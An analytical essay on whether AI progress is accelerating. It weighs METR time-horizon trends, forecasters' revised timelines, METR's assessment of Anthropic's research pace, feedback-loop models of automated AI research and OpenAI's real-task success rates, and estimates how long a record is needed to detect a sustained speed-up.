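Even if the trend eventually bends upward, we can't infer from that when the bend begins. If horizons doubled every four months until they reached a working year, and only then sped up, METR's plot would still be straight today. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows no sign of a bend either, with difficulty rising steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

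Greenblatt thinks growth in 50% horizons is already accelerating on software tasks that are easy to check. METR's published doubling times don't show this, since the November figure of about 110 days is longer than January's 89. But they don't rule it out, because the human completion times for most of METR's longest tasks are only estimates.

Even if horizons did rise sharply for Kokotajlo's reason, AI research wouldn't necessarily speed up. Ord points out that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so a very long horizon need not shorten the time it takes to build the next model.

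### Why forecasters looked beyond time horizons

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, based its forecasts on time horizons. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimated when AI would reach it.

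In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and a colleague, Eli Lifland, cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

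A rough calculation shows how much such a forecast depends on acceleration. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is eight doublings away.

| Required 80% horizon | Steady 3.6-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 29 months | 20 months |
| Three working years | 34 months | 23 months |

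Acceleration brings the forecasters' date forward by 8 to 12 months, more than cutting the requirement from three years to one would.

In August, the group added two methods that don't rely on horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. Nobody knows which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. People also disagree strongly about how much horizon growth accelerates as effective compute increases, and the forecast depends heavily on the answer.

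Their preferred new method extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching that level in about May 2028.

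The five-month figure is a judgement. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias could not produce a rise this steep.

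The other method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and the group's forecasts barely changed until three months later, when they shifted a great deal after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic.

### The feedback loop and what it requires

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback argument into three steps. More capable AI has to supply much more research labour. The extra labour has to produce much more research, even though researchers also need computing power for experiments. The extra research has to improve AI enough to keep the loop going, even though new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

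That last condition has a simple mathematical form. Ord sets out a standard economic model of research, which we can write as

$$g_S \propto \frac{E}{S^{\beta}}$$

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, $g_S$ is its growth rate and *E* is research effort. The exponent *β* determines how quickly further progress gets harder. When *S* doubles, researchers need 2^*β* times as much effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

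If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. Progress then speeds up if *β* is below 1, because effort rises more than difficulty does, and slows down if *β* is above 1.

We can estimate *β* from the past. When software improves at a steady rate, effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so *β* is the growth rate of effort divided by that of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares the two rates, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would make the loop strong enough to accelerate.

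The result depends on what counts as effort. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the number of researchers doubles each year and only researchers count as effort, *β* is ln 2 / ln 3.5, or 0.55. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress 36% faster.

Now suppose that experiments matter as much as labour and that compute for experiments grows fourfold a year. Effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute, so it grows 2.8-fold a year, which raises *β* to 0.83. If the company's stock of chips stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles labour but raises effort by only 41%, while difficulty rises by 78%, so each doubling now slows progress by about 20%.

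The same history of progress is therefore consistent with either a feedback loop that sustains itself or one that fades, depending on how much experiments matter. But the model may understate the loop because, as Ord points out, it counts only cheaper AI researchers, and real research could also make them smarter.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence about this loop. Then METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

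METR compared Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
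| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

METR suggests that Anthropic may differ from the wider industry because its earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The industry-wide figure of 1.4 is arguably more relevant than the headline figure to the growth of the best available models.

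Progress was already fast during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, just after that period begins. A further speed-up by a factor of 1.4 would make progress about 2.7 times as fast as before 2024. This would be a second acceleration, which we would not expect if RL had caused a single shift.

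METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

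Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence to withhold information that could help competitors. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 quoted researchers mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

The unreleased models in METR's data make it much harder to argue that capability jumped when Mythos arrived and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz writes that someone could make that argument from the public models alone.

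AI progress at Anthropic could still slow again for a reason unrelated to feedback. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos with more compute than its own trend predicts, in which case the jump would be temporary. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this. The paper also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

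Published time horizons don't yet show growth at twice the earlier pace. dprkay notes that steady growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so if ECI grows twice as fast, the doubling time should halve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days. At twice that pace, Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon would have grown to more than 400 hours within a year, and at 1.4 times the pace, to about 120 hours. GPT-6 Astra's measured horizon was about 40 hours.

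The comparison is loose because GPT-6 Astra is another company's model, METR measured it on a newer task suite, and the Anthropic data include models the public has never seen. But anyone who cites METR's assessment as evidence that growth in time horizons is accelerating has to explain why the horizons themselves haven't started growing faster.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

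If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling and that training compute kept growing at its old pace. Since progress comes from both training compute and better software, the whole speed-up must then come from software. If software had supplied half of earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If it had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

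Better software comes from both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that compute for experiments has not sped up. The rate of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic can hire people only at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice its old pace. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the necessary speed-up is roughly tenfold by now.

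The economic model gives a rough estimate of this effect's strength. If, as before, the number of researchers doubles each year and experimental compute quadruples, AI's uplift to labour has to grow eightfold a year for software to keep improving at twice its old rate. An uplift that starts at fourfold would have to reach about 9.5-fold after five months.

In the same model, if the uplift stopped growing, software progress would lose half of its extra speed in about five months and gradually return to the old rate. A large but fixed amount of help from AI therefore produces a temporary speed-up, much as a one-time increase in RL's share of compute does. Sustaining even a constant faster pace requires AI to become steadily more useful to researchers.

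Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, with reading, thinking and typing all ten times faster. This would be a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because teams lose time to coordination. It would also leave little room for work that AI can't speed up. If meetings or waiting for decisions took 10% of a researcher's time and AI couldn't shorten them, AI would have to do everything else instantly to make the researcher ten times faster overall.

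Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift from internal models, close to Cotra's result. But self-reports may be too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift, in Cotra's sense, was very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in the company's own research, describes their performance as uneven.

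The answer depends heavily on how much of the speed-up AI caused. This table repeats the steps in Cotra's calculation that come before the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and it assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Software | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 1.7 times (roughly 80% of METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
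| 1.45 times (half of that estimate) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.3 times (80% of the estimate for all developers) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate budget from research compute.

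Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both rose above trend by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the extra software progress. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% reduces AI's share to 44%. The argument shows that Anthropic had reason to increase research compute in step with labour, but data on its research compute would be needed to establish whether it did.

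If AI's help is useful only when companies buy matching amounts of compute, progress can keep accelerating only while they can afford the chips.

### Shorter timelines without a self-sustaining loop

In a reply to METR's assessment, Davidson finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. Davidson finds only moderate evidence that, once this happens, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of compute.

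Davidson's view has changed most on research labour, because a modest rise in ECI seems to have produced a large rise in the work AI does. It has changed less on how far extra labour speeds up research. Some economists expect progress to stall if labour speeds up and compute does not, and a doubling of the pace of progress appears to refute the strongest version of that view. However, Davidson assumes that only labour accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes. Compute could also become a bottleneck later, and some better algorithms may work only at larger scales of training.

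Davidson credits part of the recent speed-up to RL, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. Davidson takes this as slight evidence that research improves AI by more than expected. The less AI contributed to the speed-up, the more this part of the argument matters, because something else must explain the rest.

In the feedback argument, Davidson treats gains from RL as a sign that research pays off well in general. But if RL was a rare find whose gains run out as its share of compute stops rising, as the case for a one-time shift holds, those gains are weak evidence of how easily the next improvements will come.

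The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly than Davidson. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

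| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

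The first three methods don't include any extra speed-up from automation. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on the recent pace continuing, and it could be right even if the doubling time stopped shrinking now.

The February date is the least reliable. It comes only from runs that were very unlikely under the model, which rest on unusual combinations of assumptions, and the forecasters suspect that parts of the model were wrong. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

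### Acceleration as a passage between two exponentials

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord shows how a working feedback loop could take growth from one steady exponential to a faster one without accelerating it forever.

The key quantity is the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to a better successor that can do research in its turn. It is related to the doubling time by

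$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{generation time}}{\log_2(\text{improvement per generation})}$$

If each generation of AI takes eight months and is four times as capable as the last, capability doubles every four months. The doubling time can shrink if generations get shorter or each one brings a larger improvement.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date. Larger improvements can't substitute for this, because with a fixed generation time only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, and each is finite.

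AI might shorten generation times considerably, but they probably have a minimum. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

Growth would then accelerate only while AI is taking over the work from human researchers and generations are getting shorter. After that, growth would be exponential at a faster rate than before, provided each generation improves capability by the same proportion. Ord expects this growth to level off eventually as capability approaches a ceiling.

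Suppose each generation doubles the time horizon. The first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a floor of 1.5 months. Starting from five hours, the horizon doubles ten times in the first 26 months and reaches 5,120 hours. Until then, it follows the same path as the curve without a floor, which becomes infinite in month 40. After that, it doubles every 1.5 months and reaches about three million hours in month 40.

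A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still lead to faster exponential growth. In the earlier example, labour and experiments matter equally, and a fully automated loop fades when compute is fixed. If compute instead keeps growing fourfold a year, the number of AI researchers grows with both chip supply and software efficiency. Software progress then settles at a steady rate of about 67-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

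Together with the growth in training compute, this makes overall progress 2.1 times as fast as before. A seven-month doubling time would fall to about 3.3 months and stay there. The factor would be 3.0 if the human workforce had been growing by 50% a year instead of doubling, and 1.6 if it had been tripling. These factors are close to the estimate Davidson cites, that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

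A total can also move from one exponential growth rate to a faster one without any feedback, as its fastest-growing part comes to make up more of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rose. It would level off there unless Anthropic's own growth sped up.

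Revenue may still contribute to a wider feedback loop, because companies can spend it on more compute. This loop is slower than one based on software alone, since investment, new chips and data centres take time. The extra compute would also ease the bottleneck that Davidson worries about.

The timing makes feedback a poor explanation for the 2024 speed-up. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a part even in late 2025, when agents were far more capable. It is more plausible that RL caused most of the first speed-up and that AI's own research contributed to a second one in 2026. If so, the two are linked, because RL made agents good enough at software to help with later research.

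Such a history would count as sustained acceleration for as long as each gain in capability shortens the time needed to develop the next generation. dprkay suspects that something like this is happening, with progress at Anthropic about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and twice the old rate only recently. The measurements are too noisy to confirm it. Even if doubling times were clearly shrinking, Ord's result means that no finite stretch of growth can show whether the acceleration will continue or growth will settle at a faster pace.

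## Whether the speed-up extends beyond tasks that can be checked automatically

If RL on automatically scored tasks caused the speed-up, work that computers can't score should show little of it, whereas a general acceleration in AI progress should appear widely, in choosing research directions as well as in coding. The main evidence for a speed-up covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but notes that they mostly cover programming and maths, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

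Gains confined to tasks that can be checked automatically could still sustain acceleration, so breadth is an imperfect test. The feedback loop needs AI that speeds up AI research, and much of that research is programming. If agents keep getting better at writing and running experiments but never at choosing them, progress could still accelerate for as long as running experiments is what limits researchers.

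Broad gains wouldn't prove that the acceleration is sustained. A single improvement to pretraining could help a model with almost everything, and reinforcement learning on code may teach habits, such as checking one's work, that carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a programming test, so easy checking doesn't guarantee one.

### Horizons without written reasoning

One way to look for the source of the faster growth is to measure models' time horizons when they can't write out their reasoning. A June 2026 study estimated that these horizons doubled about once a year, though the pace varied between domains.

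At that rate, a horizon doubles in a year, while at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months it grows about tenfold. If both rates held for the same tasks, the advantage from writing out reasoning and using tools would grow fivefold a year and account for about 70% of the doublings at METR's rate.

This suggests that much of the faster growth came from written reasoning becoming longer and better, which is what RL trains most directly. Ord similarly found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better than its predecessor when both reasoned at the same length. But the comparison is rough, because RL changes the whole model, and forbidding written reasoning doesn't remove all of RL's effects. The tasks also differ, since few questions that a model can answer without written reasoning resemble a week of software work.

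The study found that an exponential fits the growth of these horizons more naturally than a hyperbolic curve. This counts against models' unaided ability heading towards infinity at a finite date. It is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because agents that do research can write out their reasoning.

### A faster pace in pretraining

Pretraining involves no scored tasks, so a speed-up there would be hard to attribute to RL. Researchers track pretraining progress with *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. In November 2026, METR reanalysed OpenAI's perplexity data and found that improvement had accelerated starting around March.

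gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining seems to have followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for a further run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks any other explanation has to beat it.

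A catch-up in pretraining can look like an acceleration. If two years of delayed gains arrive over six months, on top of the usual gains, pretraining improves five times as fast as usual for that half year. Its average pace over the whole 30 months is unchanged. Such a catch-up would help models on many kinds of work, whether or not the work can be checked automatically, but it would end once the delayed gains ran out. While it lasted, it could also hide a slowdown in the gains from RL.

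### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update added a few tasks that require judgement and that no program can score. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

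The models have improved, however. METR rated the best designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design could clear the bar and still not be good enough for METR to use if the bar marks only a respectable attempt.

These grades show that judgement lags behind coding, but they can't show whether progress in judgement has sped up. They have no fixed unit, so nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is one doubling or five. Detecting a change of pace also requires grades from at least three dates, because the latest step is a speed-up only if models improved less in the year before. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Faisal adds that the small number of tasks makes prediction even harder.

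In an older study, Kwa and colleagues rated their original tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace to the rest, so weak performance doesn't necessarily mean slow improvement. All those tasks had automatic scorers, though, so the result doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

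### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe something closer to ordinary work, because their own researchers give tasks to agents all day. OpenAI published such data in November 2026, grouping research tasks by how long a person would need and estimating how often agents finished them without human intervention. The table gives the results reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

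| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed on about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true because the system may complete some multi-day tasks, get help with others, and receive clearer instructions than most of OpenAI's agents do. The Rundown AI notes that in the September data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. The September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

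Whether a task can be checked automatically doesn't fully explain whether agents can do it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Yet a computer can usually test whether code for running a model works and how fast it is. Difficulty, unfamiliar code and missing background knowledge may matter as much as whether a task has an automatic scorer.

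OpenAI's researchers still complain about agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the study sampled, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This is weak evidence that agents' contribution is broadening, because it rests on recollections about two models.

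Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), however, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components while people remain involved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen (2026) also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Naam's case against the extrapolations

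Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks these data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to score them, while real work is messy, even in computer science.

Naam compares 80% horizons. According to Faisal, Naam puts them at about nine minutes on Google's real research tasks and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes on OpenAI's. Naam also uses the same models' ECI scores to estimate the horizons METR's method would give. These estimates are 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's tasks and 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots both horizons by a factor of more than 110.

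Naam also compares the companies' figures with the best model available on 1 September, whichever company made it. The ECI method gives that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply central estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

METR's own measurements suggest a smaller gap. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, roughly 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Unless some other model was far ahead of GPT-6 Astra in September, most of the difference between 40 and 133 comes from the extrapolation.

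More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

METR's measured trend alone can't explain that tripling unless OpenAI's agents got worse. At the measured doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 in the four months from June to October. For the gap to triple while OpenAI's horizon stayed flat, the forecast would have to double every two and a half months, or faster if OpenAI's horizon grew. A rapidly widening gap is therefore partly evidence against the forecast, which may have included an acceleration that had not been measured.

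### Why the levels differ

If the horizon on real tasks is always one thirty-third of METR's, both horizons have the same doubling time, so the gap doesn't affect whether growth is accelerating. Real work would reach each milestone five doublings later, or about 18 months later at 3.6 months per doubling. That delay matters a great deal for forecasts of when AI can automate research.

Much of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a job, while OpenAI's task lengths presumably reflect how long its own researchers take, and they know the code and the project. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR's staff were on their own code, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold.

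Impossible tasks could explain more of it. Some requests are too vague, depend on information the agent can't get, or ask for a result that doesn't exist. METR drops tasks with faulty instructions or scoring, but a busy researcher doesn't check every request first. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would stay near zero however much agents improved. Naam's choice of 80% makes the comparison especially sensitive to this problem.

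Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports that on Anthropic's own index, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. The index is based partly on Claude's own ratings, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

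If Anthropic were ahead of other companies, that would affect only the comparison with the best available model. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would remain, because they compare each company's models with estimates for those same models. Anthropic's index is also a poor guide to the doubling time, because the share of work that an AI leads can jump once agents become reliable enough to trust.

### How fast the real-task horizon has grown

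OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of growth. The calculation below fits METR's S-curve to the two groups of tasks, using the geometric midpoint of each group (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the length of all its tasks. The last two rows show the results if a fifth of the tasks in each group are impossible and are left out.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
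| 35% success | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |
| 50%, possible tasks only | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 3.9 months |
| 80%, possible tasks only | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6.0 months |

The October 80% horizon is 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure, and has hardly grown since March, while the 50% horizon has more than doubled. On METR's tasks, the two usually grow at nearly the same rate. Here they grew at different rates because the fitted curve became flatter between March and October, so success now falls off more gradually as tasks get longer.

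A ceiling on success rates would produce that flattening. Improving agents would approach the ceiling on shorter tasks first, so further gains would show up mainly on longer ones. Assuming that a fifth of tasks are impossible cuts the estimated doubling time of the 80% horizon from 19 months to six. The slow growth that Naam emphasises could therefore mean that agents are still unreliable at short tasks, or that people keep giving them some tasks nobody could finish.

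The 50% figures are more useful for the dispute because they are closer to the task lengths that OpenAI's groups cover. A five-month doubling time is shorter than the seven months of the old trend but longer than METR's latest figure. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors because it uses only two success rates for each month. If agents had succeeded on 42% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the estimated doubling time would be about 11 months.

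Changes in which tasks researchers delegate add a larger uncertainty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of routine tasks and 6% of open-ended ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of both, it succeeds 23% of the time. If they learn to give it only routine tasks, its success rate rises to 40% without the agent improving. An increase of that size would account for most of the rise OpenAI observed on two-to-four-hour tasks.

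The bias could also run in the opposite direction. OpenAI says agents are taking on increasingly complex work, and harder requests would hide some of their improvement. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could do something similar by running older models on a sample of October's requests.

OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks cover only March to October 2026, so even an accurate growth rate for those seven months wouldn't show whether progress on such tasks has sped up. That would take an earlier rate for comparison, from before 2024 or at least from before the second acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. METR's estimate for Anthropic does compare two periods, but it covers clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't provide an earlier rate for messier work.

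## Measurements that would tell the readings apart

OpenAI's seven months of data are too short a record to reveal a change of pace, and we can calculate roughly how long a record would have to be. Suppose METR measures *N* leading models, released at even intervals over *T* years, and fits this curve to their horizons:

$$n(t) = a + bt + ct^2$$

Here *n* is the number of doublings after *t* years, and *c* measures how much the line bends. *c* is zero for steady exponential growth, and also for a one-time shift if the record starts after the shift. It is positive for sustained acceleration.

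If each measured horizon has an independent error of *s* doublings, the standard error of *c*, meaning the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is about

$$\frac{s}{T^2}\sqrt{\frac{180}{N}}$$

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so *s* is about 0.5.

The table assumes six leading models a year. It compares the standard error with the *c* we would get by fitting the curve to the 10% rule if the first doubling took four months. The last column gives the chance that an ordinary 5% significance test would detect the bend.

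| Length of record | Models | Standard error of *c* | *c* under the 10% rule | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.5 | 0.95 | about 50% |
| 3 years | 18 | 0.2 | 2.1 | nearly certain |

After one year, the test's chance of detecting a sustained acceleration would be little higher than its 5% false-alarm rate. After two years, it would be about 50%. If each doubling were only 5% shorter than the last, the chance of detection would be about 10% after two years and 58% after three.

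Waiting helps far more than testing extra models, because the error shrinks with the square of the time covered but only with the square root of the number of models. METR would need to test 192 models in one year to learn as much as it would from 12 models over two years.

A return to the old trend would be easier to spot because it only requires measuring the slope. With six models over one year, the standard error of the slope is about 0.7 doublings a year. Horizons double 3.3 times a year at the current rate and 1.7 times at the old one, a gap of more than two standard errors, so a slowdown of that size would have a better than even chance of showing up within a year.

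More than two years have passed since the preview of o1, but no single suite reliably measures all the models released since then. TH1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, and TH2 is new. METR could shorten the wait for comparable measurements by running older models on TH2. When it introduced TH1.1, it managed to rerun only some older models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and the oldest ones needed major changes to the software that runs them.

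### Shared tasks and changing suites

The calculation treats each model's error as independent, but all the models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks are easy for their length, every horizon is too long by the same factor. That error changes *a* but not *c*, so sharing tasks makes the shape of the trend easier to measure but its level harder. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the relevant *s* would fall to 0.35, and the chance of detecting the 10% rule in two years would rise to about 80%.

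Errors that depend on task length do not cancel in this way. Suppose METR's estimates of human time are accurate for the first models in a two-year record but increasingly too high for longer tasks, so that the last horizons are twice as long as they should be. If the error grows with the square of time, it adds 0.25 to *c*, about a quarter of what the 10% rule would produce. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the same error would affect them all. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of task difficulty against human time, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

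A change of suite can distort *c* more. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1, or 0.6 doublings. If a new suite lengthened every horizon measured after the switch by that much, switching 18 months into a two-year record would add 0.44 to *c*, nearly half of the signal. Switching after six months would subtract 0.44 and hide much of a real acceleration. Switching exactly halfway would leave *c* unchanged but make growth look faster throughout. METR can correct for the step if it runs several models on both suites.

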